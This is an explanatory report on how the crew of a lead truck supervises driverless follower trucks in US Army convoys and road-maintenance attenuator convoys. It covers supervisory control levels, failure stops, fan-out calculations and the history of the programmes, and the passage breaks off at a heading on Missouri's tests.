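# Supervising autonomous truck convoys from a crewed lead vehicle

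## How a crewed truck leads unmanned trucks and what its crew must supervise

A leader-follower convoy is a line of trucks in which only the first, the leader, has people aboard. A driver controls the leader manually. The followers drive themselves along the leader's path, using radio messages from the leader and their own sensors. Armies want these convoys so that fewer soldiers are exposed to roadside bombs, and road agencies want them so that nobody has to sit in the truck that shields a work crew from traffic. Besides driving, the leader's crew must watch the followers and step in when something goes wrong.

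*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes a US Army convoy led by a heavy cargo truck that the Army calls the Palletized Load System. The lead truck carries a driver and a truck commander, who has charge of the vehicle. Four trucks of the same type follow with empty cabs. At the time, the Army planned to reach nine followers in the 2030s, behind an armoured vehicle carrying a driver, a commander and a gunner. This would change the follower ratio, the number of followers that one lead crew supervises, from 1:4 to 1:9 and add one soldier to the lead vehicle. Soldiers who would otherwise have driven the followers could rest or crew the armed escort vehicles.

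The lead crew sees and commands the followers through an operator control unit, a screen with controls in the leader's cab.

### The Robotic Follower programme

The arrangement owes much to the Army's Robotic Follower programme of the early 2000s. In *Robotic Follower Experimentation Results*, Jaczkowski (2003) argued that a soldier should go first because soldiers are good at reading terrain and can pick a path that avoids serious obstacles, offers cover and keeps the radio link open. A robot that only repeats that path needs less perception and intelligence than one that scouts ahead, and it can go faster.

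In an initial demonstration in September 2001, the leader radioed its satellite position at set intervals and the follower drove to each point in order. In February and March 2003 the programme tested a more capable version at Fort Bliss, with Strykers, eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, as both leader and follower. On a 15.9-kilometre road circuit, at about 30 kilometres an hour and with a 50-metre gap, the follower strayed no more than 0.45 metres to the side of the leader's track. On a 3-kilometre cross-country loop the largest sideways error was 7.0 metres. The fastest run reached 65 kilometres an hour with a 100-metre gap. In another test the engineers set the follower's delay to six hours. The leader drove a 15-kilometre course, both vehicles returned to the motor pool, and the follower set off along the leader's path once the six hours were up.

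In *Crew integration and Automation Technologies*, Dungrani, Fearnside and Orlando (2003) described the lead vehicle, which had two crew stations. In one demonstration, the operator at one station sent the follower a series of waypoints while the operator at the other drove a second robot by remote control. Earlier military robots had required soldiers who did nothing but operate them. Jaczkowski presented the change as deliberate, saying that the lead vehicle's crew would carry out its own mission and also control the follower.

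### How a follower works

A follower needs the leader's path, so the leader records its position as it moves and radios the points to the follower, which steers from one to the next. Engineers call these points breadcrumbs, or e-crumbs. In 2003, satellite positions alone were too inaccurate for this. Jaczkowski put the possible error at up to 100 metres for each vehicle, so a follower could run as much as 200 metres to one side of the soldier's chosen path. The programme therefore added inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, and gave both vehicles the same terrain sensors so that each could match its surroundings to a stored elevation map. By 2015, the Army required a follower to stay within nine inches (23 centimetres) of the leader's track, according to a defence-industry conference panel, NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015).

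A follower retraces the leader's path, so it makes each manoeuvre later than the leader does. If the leader pulls off the shoulder into a traffic lane, a follower 50 metres back stays on the shoulder until it reaches the place where the leader turned.

The follower also compares its position and speed with the leader's and works the throttle and brakes to hold the gap that the crew has set. In 2015 the Army required gaps of 10 to 150 metres at speeds from 3 to 55 miles an hour (5 to 89 kilometres an hour). Road agencies use a similar system on truck-mounted attenuators, which are trucks with a crash cushion on the back. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Truck Mounted Attenuator (ATMA) Toolkit*, which four state agencies and Pennsylvania State University put together in 2025, the crew can set a gap from 25 to 1,600 feet (about 8 to 490 metres) and tell the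 follower to drive up to 12 feet to one side of the leader's line.

A car or a person may move onto the path after the leader has driven it, so followers carry sensors to detect obstacles. The road agencies' trucks use radar for large objects ahead, lidar (laser ranging) for the shape of the surroundings and ultrasonic sensors for objects very close to the truck. The truck stops automatically if continuing looks unsafe. Going around an obstacle is harder, and in 2015 the Army asked for followers that could do this for both fixed and moving obstacles and then return to their set gap.

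Most faults also end in a stop. The road agencies' toolkit lists a system failure, an impact, a loss of satellite positioning and an excessive following distance among the triggers. If the follower loses satellite positioning, it uses dead reckoning, estimating its position from its last known point, its speed and its turns. Errors build up as it does so, and the system halts the truck after 45 seconds. Slides in TEAM Conference's *Driverless TMA* (2023) show that Missouri's road agency worked with the same limit. Those trucks usually work at under 10 miles an hour, and at 10 miles an hour a truck covers about 200 metres in 45 seconds. At 65 kilometres an hour it would cover about 810 metres, so a limit that suits a line-painting crew would not suit a supply convoy.

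The rule is stricter for a lost radio link. Colorado's test plan calls for powering down the leader while both trucks are moving. The follower must then make an emergency stop, which also shuts off its engine and disengages the automatic driving. The Army's 2015 wording, a "safe and controlled stop", was milder. Both rules are based on the assumption that a stationary truck is safer than a moving one, which is true in a coned-off work zone but much less certain on a road that is fast or under fire.

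Some designs depend less on the leader. In the Cooperative Convoy System of SwRI, a Texas research institute, every vehicle shares its position, speed and detected objects with all the others, and each runs its own copy of the software. A follower can respond to a car that only another truck's sensors have detected.

### In the loop and on the loop

The lead crew exercises supervisory control over the followers, meaning that it sets their goals, watches them and intervenes when needed, but does not steer them continuously. The crew chooses the route and the gap between trucks. The followers carry out those choices by adjusting their steering, throttle and braking many times a second, without anyone approving each correction.

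The think tank CNAS (2015) distinguished three levels of human control over a machine. With a person in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval before continuing. With a person on the loop, it acts without waiting, but the person can intervene and stop it. With a person "out of the loop", the machine is fully autonomous and the person cannot intervene. Human-factors researchers use the same phrase for a supervisor who no longer knows what the system is doing well enough to take over. This second meaning is the useful one for convoys, because a lead crew can keep all its controls and still lose track of the trucks following it.

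Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens drew finer distinctions in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their scale has ten levels. Suppose that a follower has stopped for an obstacle and the decision is when it should move again:

| Level | What the automation does | The stopped follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A soldier walks back, looks, and drives the truck on by hand |
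| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists everything the crew could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen offers "wait" or "restart" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a restart, and the crew carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The crew presses "approve" and the truck moves |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | The truck moves in ten seconds unless the crew forbids it |
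| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The truck moves and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The truck moves, and the crew learns of it by checking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The truck moves, and a message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The truck moves, and the crew has no say |

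Up to level 5, the crew is in the loop because the truck does not act without it. At levels 6 and 7, the crew is on the loop in the full sense because the truck acts on its own but informs the crew in time to object or at least to reverse the action. At levels 8 and 9, the crew may still have a stop button but may have no reason to press it. Level 10 is full autonomy.

Different functions in one convoy can run at different levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied their scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* makes a related point with an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the flight to the target, so "in the loop" means little unless the loop is specified. In a convoy, steering and gap-keeping run at about level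 7, with the results shown on the crew's screen. The level for restarting after an obstacle depends on the design. In the Missouri slides, the operator clears the stop, which puts the decision at level 5 or below. The Army's 2015 requirement, that followers go around obstacles and close up again by themselves, would move it to level 7.

### What the crew has to notice and what it can do

When a follower stops, the leader keeps moving, the gap shown on the screen grows, and any followers behind the stopped truck must also stop. The crew can halt the whole convoy, find out why the truck stopped, and let it move again if the way is clear. Under the road agencies' procedure, a trained safety observer restarts automatic driving only after confirming that the danger has passed.

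A vehicle that cuts into the convoy is harder for the crew to handle from the lead truck. The follower should detect it and slow or stop, but the vehicle is still between the follower and the truck ahead, and its driver may not realise that the truck behind has nobody in it. The crew can slow down until the vehicle leaves. They can also shorten the gaps in advance to discourage cutting in, but this leaves the trucks less room to brake.

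If a following truck's estimate of its own position is wrong, the control unit's screen can show the truck on the leader's path while the truck is leaving the road. To catch this, the crew needs evidence that does not come from that estimate, such as a mirror, a camera or a call from someone further back. This is one good reason for the road agencies' rule that the lead and following trucks keep each other in clear view.

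When the radio link fails, the crew can no longer monitor or control the follower. The road agencies' trucks therefore carry a second data radio and a separate emergency-stop radio. Several states still reported intermittent losses, and the toolkit warns of interference from industrial equipment and nearby infrastructure. If every radio fails, the crew has to rely on the follower having stopped, then go and check that it has.

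The least disruptive way for the crew to intervene is to change the gap between trucks. Some designs, such as SwRI's, also let the crew command a single truck. Remote driving is possible in principle, and an operator in the Robotic Follower programme's lead vehicle drove a robot that way in 2003, but it needs a good video link and a person's full attention. Even simple commands are awkward to give in a moving cab. Dungrani and colleagues found that operators lost finger contact with a touch screen as their vehicle crossed desert berms, and often had to repeat a spoken command before the system recognised it.

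The last resort is to send someone back. In the 2015 panel, Joseph Bell, an Army contractor, worked through a case in which a bomb damages the first follower in a group of three trucks, and the second follower loses its signal and stops. The vehicles beyond the blast drive clear, the gun trucks behind it form a defensive perimeter, and the crews report in. Once the area is secure, the convoy commander reprograms the undamaged follower to join the next group. Soldiers on foot then attach a tow bar to the damaged truck, and the last follower pulls it away. Bell's convoy had nine cargo trucks and 27 people, most of them in escort vehicles, so people were nearby to help. A lead crew of two with nine followers and no escort could not do the same.

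### Driving and supervising

The lead crew's first job is to drive the leader by hand, which alone is harder than driving a single truck. The road agencies tell their drivers to avoid anything the follower cannot safely copy, to slow down for corners, and to enter a junction or change lanes only when there is room and time for both trucks. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) also notes that the system places extra requirements on the lead truck's driver.

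Besides driving the lead truck, the crew must supervise the followers, a job that falls to the driver or the vehicle commander. A driver who does both has to watch the road ahead and the trucks behind. The road agencies ask for a safety observer who watches the follower without interruption, which no one can do while steering a truck through traffic. Giving the job to the commander lets the driver watch the road, but the commander's attention is still divided, since an Army truck commander also navigates, talks on the radio and looks out for threats.

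### Distance and delay

A small calculation shows what the crew is up against. Take the speed of the fastest test in 2003, 65 kilometres an hour, or about 18 metres a second, and the nine followers that the Army was planning for in 2021. Assume that every gap is 50 metres and ignore the length of the trucks. The last follower is then

9 × 50 m = 450 m

behind the leader. If each truck is 10 metres long, the distance from the leader's front bumper to the last truck's is 540 metres, and the last truck passes any given spot 30 seconds after the leader did. A crew that saw an empty junction has 30-second-old knowledge of it by the time the last follower gets there.

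Now suppose something goes wrong at the back and the crew takes five seconds to respond. That is not slow for someone who has to look away from the road, work out which of nine trucks is in trouble, decide what to do and press the right control. In that time the last truck travels

18 m/s × 5 s = 90 m

before it even begins to brake, which is nearly twice the gap in front of it. If the eighth follower brakes hard and the ninth has equally good brakes, the ninth avoids a collision only if it starts to brake within 50 ÷ 18, or about 2.8, seconds. The crew cannot be relied on to manage that. Sideways errors leave even less time. A truck 2.5 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.6 metres to spare on each side, and a drift of 0.3 metres a second uses that up in two seconds.

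The followers therefore have to handle fast emergencies themselves. The crew can help more with slower events, but delays still matter. If a follower stops by itself and nobody notices for a minute, the leader will be more than a kilometre further down the road. Even if the leader halts at once, a soldier on foot needs at least five minutes to reach a truck 450 metres back.

### How attention fails

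The crew must handle whatever the followers' own systems miss or cannot resolve, which will be rare in a good system. Laboratory experiments on monitoring have shown that people are poor at waiting for rare events, and researchers distinguish between the different ways they fail.

A supervisor needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A commander with all three sees the gap to the sixth follower growing, realises that the truck has stopped and expects the three behind it to stop too.

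People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A crew may therefore notice a following truck drifting in the first 15 minutes but miss the same drift in the second hour.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely because it has been reliable. After weeks without a fault, a commander may glance at the mirrors every few minutes instead of every few seconds, even at the start of a shift, when the commander is not tired.

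Automation bias is accepting an automated system's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A crew shows this bias if it carries on because the screen shows a follower on its path and recommends continuing, even though the crew has seen in the mirror that the truck has two wheels in the ditch. Checking the mirror more often would not have helped, because the crew already had the evidence and followed the screen instead.

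## The US Army's Expedient Leader Follower and its successor

Between 2016 and 2023 the US Army developed a leader-follower system called Expedient Leader Follower, and a working truck company trained with it on 60 cargo trucks. The Army closed the programme without publishing how often the soldiers had to intervene. Outsiders can learn about supervision only from the written procedures, a few remarks by soldiers and officials, and some arithmetic.

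### From Fort Bliss to Fort Polk

An early version went to Fort Bliss, Texas, in October 2016 for a two-week exercise in which soldiers tried out 41 new concepts and pieces of equipment. *AWA brings 3-D printing, customized missile warning, autonomous vehicles to warfight* (Lopez, 2016) reports that five Palletized Load System trucks carried the system and two Humvees served as command vehicles. *AWA 17-1 Leader Follower Assessment* (Brutus, 2016), an Army video, puts the number of trucks at four. At a demonstration for reporters, one truck followed another down a dirt road. A safety rider sat in the second truck, ready to take over if the automation failed, and held his hands outside the cab to show that he was not steering.

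Any truck could lead or follow. Each warned its driver of danger with lights and sounds, and braked or steered by itself if the driver did nothing. No one sees or hears the warnings in an empty follower unless they also appear in the lead truck.

Army officers at Fort Bliss estimated that a five-truck convoy would need two soldiers instead of ten, which would also let the same unit move more supplies. Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler, in *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team*, later tested the supply claim in a 21-day simulation of a brigade that could carry only 58 percent of its equipment and supplies with its own transport. With leader-follower convoys, the brigade almost never fell below two days of supply. That result depends on one crew being able to run the whole convoy.

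The organisers at Fort Bliss stopped the exercise three times to collect the soldiers' opinions. According to *Army tests new warfighting tech at Army Warfighting Assessment* (Lopez, 2016), the Army could then field a piece of equipment, ask for improvements or reject it. Neither of the two articles reports what the soldiers thought of the trucks, but the Army continued the project. In 2018 it gave Robotic Research, a Maryland company, a three-year contract worth $49.7 million for the automated-driving kits. Oshkosh Defense supplied the electronic controls for steering, throttle and brakes.

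The kits went to the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which had 60 trucks in squads of ten. The soldiers had first trained on the kits by early 2020 and began a year-long demonstration that September. Every month they took the trucks out for three to five days. In 2021 Army Times reported that the convoys had covered at least 2,000 unmanned miles (3,200 kilometres), although soldiers rode along.

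That is a short distance for judging reliability. In the requirements shown at the 2015 NDIA panel, the Army asked for an average of at least 15,000 miles between faults serious enough to make the system abort. If such faults occur at random, 2,000 miles without one would show with 95 percent confidence only that the average is above about 670 miles. Showing an average of 15,000 miles would take about 45,000 miles without such a fault. The Army drove another 3,000 miles or more at an exercise in Arizona in autumn 2021, but it used three types of vehicle and two versions of the software, so the two totals cannot simply be added.

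The software also kept changing. Tadjdeh (2022), in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, described a cycle in which soldiers reported problems and developers issued an update every 90 days. Soldiers quickly got the changes they asked for, but a supervisor's experience with one version may not apply to the next. A crew that has learned where the followers tend to fail has to check whether they still fail there.

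### The crew's work

Most of the Army's published concept of operations, its description of how units would use the system, is in the 2015 slides. It limits the system to combat zones, on the stretch of road between origin and destination, with no civilian traffic nearby. Major Benjamin Hormann, the Army's project officer, told reporters in 2021 that a follower does not stop at a stop sign or turn left on its own, so the limit makes sense.

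Before departure, the crew sets each truck to one of four modes (off, manual, leader or follower) and forms the trucks into a line. The driver then drives the lead truck. Slides from NDIA (2017) describe a separate commander's interface for setting up and monitoring the vehicles, so the truck commander supervises them. The gunner planned for the nine-follower version could help by looking back at the followers, but would also have to operate a weapon and look for threats.

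The planned number of followers varied considerably. CNAS (2018) cited a report that the Army wanted one truck to direct seven followers, starting with up to three that could still take a driver.

| Date | Followers per leader | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | Worked example of a bombed convoy | NDIA |
| 2015 | 3, with a required range of 3 to 7 | Concept of operations | NDIA |
| 2016 | 4 | Example given at Fort Bliss | Lopez |
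| 2018 | Up to 3 at first, then 7 | Plan | CNAS |
| About 2019 | 2 to 9 | Stated capability | Bobzin and colleagues |
| 2021 | 4 | Training at Fort Polk | Johnson and colleagues |
| 2030s | 9 | Goal | Johnson and colleagues |

Accounts of the training at Fort Polk conflict on convoy size. Army Times wrote that the company typically ran nine followers, and a Robotic Research executive spoke of convoys of seven or eight vehicles. Ellen Johnson's figure of four is the most credible, since she commanded the company. The goal was nine followers because that would let one crew move a complete squad.

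According to the slides, procedures would resemble those of an ordinary convoy except at halts, on arrival and on contact with the enemy. The slides contain no new drills for these situations, apart from Bell's case of the bombed follower. In 2021 a field team at Fort Polk was still collecting data to decide how the Army's motor transport manual would have to change.

These situations are difficult for fairly clear reasons. When an ordinary convoy halts, every truck has two soldiers who can look around it, check the load and guard it. If only the lead truck has a crew, nine loaded trucks stand unattended along several hundred metres of road. Someone also has to park all nine when the convoy arrives.

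Enemy contact is harder still, because a follower that loses its radio link stops even if it is under attack, as in Bell's case. An enemy with a jammer could therefore stop a convoy without a bomb. Robotic Research was working on "safe harbor" functions to control what a truck does during an attack or after a sensor failure. A truck that drove itself out of an ambush would relieve the crew of a decision they may have no time to make, but it would also be moving without their control, possibly near soldiers on foot.

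### What the soldiers reported

The Army published no rates of takeovers or unplanned stops for Expedient Leader Follower, and no breakdown of their causes. Its public accounts also contain no measurements of workload or trust. By contrast, researchers ran field experiments on soldiers for an earlier system called CAST.

The few reported requests and changes all concern slow manoeuvres, mostly at the beginning and end of a trip. Soldiers asked for grid lines on the cameras they used for remote driving, to improve their awareness of the truck's surroundings, and received them 90 days later. This suggests that they found it hard to judge distance or direction through a camera. Other updates let the trucks form a column on command and park themselves end to end or side by side. Another let a convoy with trailers reverse without a soldier climbing out to insert a locking pin. Crews may have had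 to do the most by hand during these manoeuvres, but without counts this is a guess.

Johnson and colleagues wrote that the trucks had shown they could drive on any surface "as if every truck had a full crew operating it". All three writers were well placed to know, but two were not independent, since one commanded the company and the other was the official leading development of the capability. The article gives no figures to support the claim.

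Army Times wrote that "the human driver can step in and take over" if an obstacle or an ambush comes up, but did not make clear whether this person sits in the follower or controls it remotely. A rider with a steering wheel can correct a drifting truck in a second or two, and the lead crew may never learn that anything happened. Miles driven with such a rider are therefore evidence about the automation, but only weak evidence about supervision from the lead truck. RAND, a research institute, has compared convoys with and without people in the followers.

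If the trucks had met the reliability requirement, though, a fault that aborts the system would occur about once in 56 hours, since nine followers at 30 miles an hour cover 270 truck-miles every hour. A long convoy run can last 17 hours, so a commander might complete three without seeing one such fault, and that kind of rarity leads to complacency and missed signals. Stops for obstacles would be more frequent, but the commander would learn little from them about how to recognise a truck that is failing without stopping.

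### How many followers can one crew handle?

The target of nine comes from the size of a truck squad. Whether one crew can supervise that many is a separate question, and robotics researchers have a formula for it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". They estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back up. Each robot works alone for NT and then occupies the person for IT, so the number of robots that the person can attend to in one such cycle is

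fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Take a follower that runs for 18 minutes on average before it needs help, and a commander who needs two minutes to sort it out. These numbers are invented, since the Army has not published real ones. The formula gives

18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10

which seems to leave room for nine followers and one to spare. But nine followers would take up 18 of every 20 minutes, or 90 percent of the commander's time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cited several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent limit allows seven followers, before the commander has read a map or answered the radio.

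The two minutes are also likely to grow as followers are added. Olsen and Goodrich divided an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. More robots make the first two steps longer. A commander who turns from the radio to the sixth follower has to work out where that truck is, what its camera is showing and what stopped it. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. An alert that identifies the truck in trouble shortens the search, but a badly designed one can keep sending the commander back to a truck that nobody can fix.

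**When several followers need help at once**

The formula works only if the requests don't overlap. If several arrive together, the commander deals with one truck while the others wait. If nine followers stop at the same moment and each needs a two-minute check, the first is checked immediately, the second waits two minutes, and the third waits four. The last waits 16 minutes, and the average wait is eight minutes.

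Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

For n followers that always stop together, the average wait in this example is n − 1 minutes. With four followers the wait is three minutes, and the formula gives 18 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 4.6, so the commander can cope. With five the wait is four minutes, and the formula gives 18 ÷ (2 + 4) + 1 = 4, so the commander cannot handle all five. Waiting has cut the capacity from ten followers to four. Four was also the number at Fort Polk, but that is a coincidence of the figures chosen here.

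Real followers would sometimes need help at the same time and sometimes not, so on these assumptions the answer lies between four and ten. The lower part of that range seems more likely because the trucks share one road, and a washed-out stretch, a dust cloud or a jammed radio channel will affect several of them. A truck that stops also halts everything behind it.

This last kind of stop is easier to clear than it looks, because the trucks at the back have nothing wrong with them. If the third follower stops for a boulder and the other six stop behind it, moving the boulder frees all seven. A single restart command for the whole line would clear the queue, but the crew would be approving the movement of trucks they had not looked at, and somebody might have walked between two of them during the halt.

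A follower can also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. If requests never coincide but the commander takes three minutes on average to notice each one, the formula again gives 18 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 4.6. Cummings and Mitchell found this to be the larger problem. In their simulation, one person supervised four drones flying planned routes on a mission against enemy air defences. The operator monitored their progress, changed the plan after surprises and gave some of the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

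The percentages come from simulated drones that flew independently of one another, so they do not apply directly to trucks in a convoy. A truck can usually stop and wait, which helps, but the trucks in a convoy depend on one another.

Neglect time also depends partly on the supervisor. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner, which shortens its neglect time even if the robot needs no help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long the robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In its study, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The number of robots people could handle fell further below what the robots would have allowed when people's estimates were further from the robots' real ability. A commander who expects a fault every three minutes will spend time on trucks that are fine,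 while one who expects none for an hour will leave a stopped truck standing.

Olsen and Goodrich also described a more direct way to find the limit, which is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. For the Army, this would mean running the same route with two followers, then four, then nine, and recording delays, missed faults and interventions each time. The Army has published no such trials. Even a good result would apply only to routine work, because fan-out averages over many interactions and leaves out emergencies that are over in three seconds.

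### Why the Army closed the programme

In 2021 the Army still planned to expand the program. Johnson and colleagues expected four more truck companies to become active in fiscal year 2023, with kits on every truck in all six companies. In January 2022 Hormann said a decision on mass production would come later. Jim Frelk of Robotic Research said the basic software needed little more work before deployment, but the sensors needed toughening and the kits had to work better with the vehicles' own equipment.

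By the end of May 2023 the Army was shutting the programme down. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* reported that the contractors would turn the fleet back into ordinary trucks and return them to the force. Robotic Research put its own funding for the last 60 months of work at $53.1 million. The Army explained the closure as a change in purchasing, in which it would look for commercial products instead of developing the technology itself. It did not mention poor performance, an accident or overloaded crews. Any of these could still have contributed, but the closure alone is not evidence that soldiers could not supervise the followers.

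### The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System

The replacement for Expedient Leader Follower is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Army began it through a prototyping competition called Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit Systems (GEARS). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the competition for the Army. Companies had to show that they could convert up to six existing military vehicles within a year of a contract and 50 or more within 30 months.

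In December 2023, Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics won agreements worth $14.8 million. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) describes the plan, using a slightly different name for the programme. Each company would build four prototypes. Up to two companies would go on to formal Army testing with two more trucks each, and the winner would add 35, for a total of 41 with the first unit.

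The Army disclosed in February 2025 that Forterra, formerly Robotic Research, and Carnegie Robotics were the two that advanced. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* quoted Major General Michelle Donahue, who expected truck companies to raise their sustained throughput by 50 percent. She also warned that a stalled defence budget could leave fielding as much as two years away.

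In May 2026 the Army announced that it intended to award a ten-year production contract. Later that year it chose Carnegie Robotics over Forterra, the company with the longest record on the earlier programme. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gave mid-fiscal 2027, or roughly spring 2027, as the target for getting prototypes to a unit. Defense Daily's earlier *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* had given early fiscal 2028.

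As of early December 2026, the Army had published no results from soldiers supervising the new trucks. Its more recent announcements concern other projects. In *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, Molinelli (2026) reported in August that the Army had chosen five companies, including Carnegie Robotics, for a project on a medium-sized supply robot for dangerous routes. In November, commercial self-driving cars and vans arrived at Fort Benning, Georgia, to be tested for transport around the base. People would drive them for the first few weeks to map the routes, according to Nieberg (2026) in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*.

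### Adding remote driving and waypoints

The U.S. Army's production notice *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) lists three operating modes. In a convoy, trucks drive themselves in formation. In remote driving, or teleoperation, a soldier controls a truck from a distance. In waypoint navigation, a truck follows a route planned in advance.

The Army already had this technology. The trucks at Fort Bliss could follow satellite waypoints without anyone driving the leader, and Wakefield (2021), in *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*, reported that the Fort Polk generation could be driven remotely. The Army now wants the truck it buys to combine leader-following, waypoint navigation and remote driving, and each requires something different from the supervisor.

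A follower drives over ground that a soldier in the lead truck crossed seconds earlier, but nobody has gone ahead of a truck on a waypoint route. The planner has worked from a map or old information, and the truck has to deal with whatever has changed since. Olsen and Goodrich expected neglect time to fall as obstacles become denser and the terrain harder, so the same truck will probably need help more often on a waypoint route. If neglect time fell from the 18 minutes in the earlier example to six, the simple formula would give 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4 trucks instead of ten, again before allowing for any waiting. The supervisor also can no longer check the mirror, look out from the cab or walk back to the truck. More of the work moves to planning, where a misplaced waypoint can send a truck the wrong way even when all its systems are working correctly.

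A remotely driven truck needs constant attention, so its neglect time is almost zero and the fan-out is about one. The commander can steer a follower stuck behind a crater around it and back onto the leader's path, but cannot watch the other eight meanwhile. If the leader keeps going at 30 miles an hour and the manoeuvre takes five minutes, the rest of the convoy covers two and a half miles (4 kilometres) with only the driver to notice a fault. Halting the convoy avoids that but leaves it standing in a combat zone. A second operator in another vehicle could do the remote driving, but this would use one of the soldiers the system was supposed to free.

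The same screen may also show trucks in different modes, with one following, another waiting for a remote driver and a third heading to a waypoint. An order to resume sends the first along the leader's path and the third to its waypoint, which may be elsewhere. Olsen and Goodrich warned that switching between robots with different abilities takes extra effort because the operator has to recall what each one can do. A commander who mistakes a truck's mode may leave it alone, believing that it is following the leader, when it is stopped and waiting for a remote driver.

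## Road-maintenance convoys with an unmanned crash-protection truck

A truck-mounted attenuator drives behind a crew painting lines, sweeping or patching a road, so that a motorist who fails to slow down hits its crash cushion instead of the workers. Several US road agencies have run these trucks as autonomous followers. Some, unlike the Army, have published accounts of what went wrong on the road and who intervened.

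An attenuator truck is there to be hit, and ordinarily someone has to drive it. Xianbiao Hu and Qing Tang reported in *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* that motorists had crashed into Missouri's slow-moving road crews more than 80 times since 2013. Guthrie (2026), in *Work zone crash in Missouri involving big rig injures 3*, described a September crash that hurt two of the state's road workers and a trucker. Kay Kelly of Colorado's road agency said in Denver Gazette's *Self-Driving CDOT crash truck protects highway workers* (2025) that the trucks are designed to be hit in place of people.

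The leader is usually the work truck itself, for example the one painting the line. Agencies want to protect the person who would otherwise drive the second truck, and they save little or no labour. *Impacts of Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator (ATMA) on INDOT Work Zone Safety* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Indiana needed three people for two trucks. One drove the leader, one sat beside the driver and only monitored the follower, and the third rode in the follower because state rules required a safety rider. If Indiana drops that rule, the convoy will still need two people, the same number as two ordinary trucks.

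### What the operator sees and controls

The defence company Kratos supplies most of these systems, which it adapted from a kit for the US military. The leader's screen shows the gap between the trucks, the follower's sideways offset, the state of the satellite signal and live video. Warnings cover navigation, the radio link, obstacles ahead of the follower and objects beside it. The follower stops for an object ahead but not for one beside it, so the operator has to decide whether an object at the side matters.

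*Caltrans Field Trials of the Intelligent Truck-Mounted Attenuator (ITMA)* (Torick, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's road agency, Caltrans, prepared its two trucks for public roads. The original video picture measured only about 4 by 2.4 inches (10 by 6 centimetres). It came from a camera on the back of the leader, and the follower blocked the camera's view of traffic approaching from behind. The team considered a swivelling or rear-facing seat for the operator, but a swivel seat would have needed approval and possibly crash tests. They instead added a second, 10-inch screen with views to the left rear, the right rear and straight behind the follower.

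The operator has two ways to stop the follower. A yellow button triggers an A-Stop, the same stop the truck makes by itself when it detects an obstacle. The operator can clear it on the screen and carry on. A red button triggers an E-Stop, which also shuts off the engine. To resume, the crew must go through the shutdown and start-up procedures and a "rollout", in which the follower creeps forward 20 to 30 feet (6 to 9 metres) before it picks up the leader's path again. An operator who is unsure what is wrong therefore has a reason to press yellow first. If the crew cannot quickly find and fix the cause of an E-Stop, the Colorado Department of Transportation toolkit requires someone to get into the cab and drive the truck by hand.

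Some interventions are more routine. Overgrown roadside brush can set off an A-Stop, which the operator clears by shifting the follower's path a few feet to the side. At a junction, the operator can pause the follower, let the leader cross, then call the follower forward. In the Missouri tests, the follower was not supposed to exceed 20 mph (32 kilometres an hour) while catching up.

If one of the two data radios fails, the follower keeps going without a backup, and the screen is meant to warn the crew. If both fail, the follower stops.

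### The Missouri tests and guidelines

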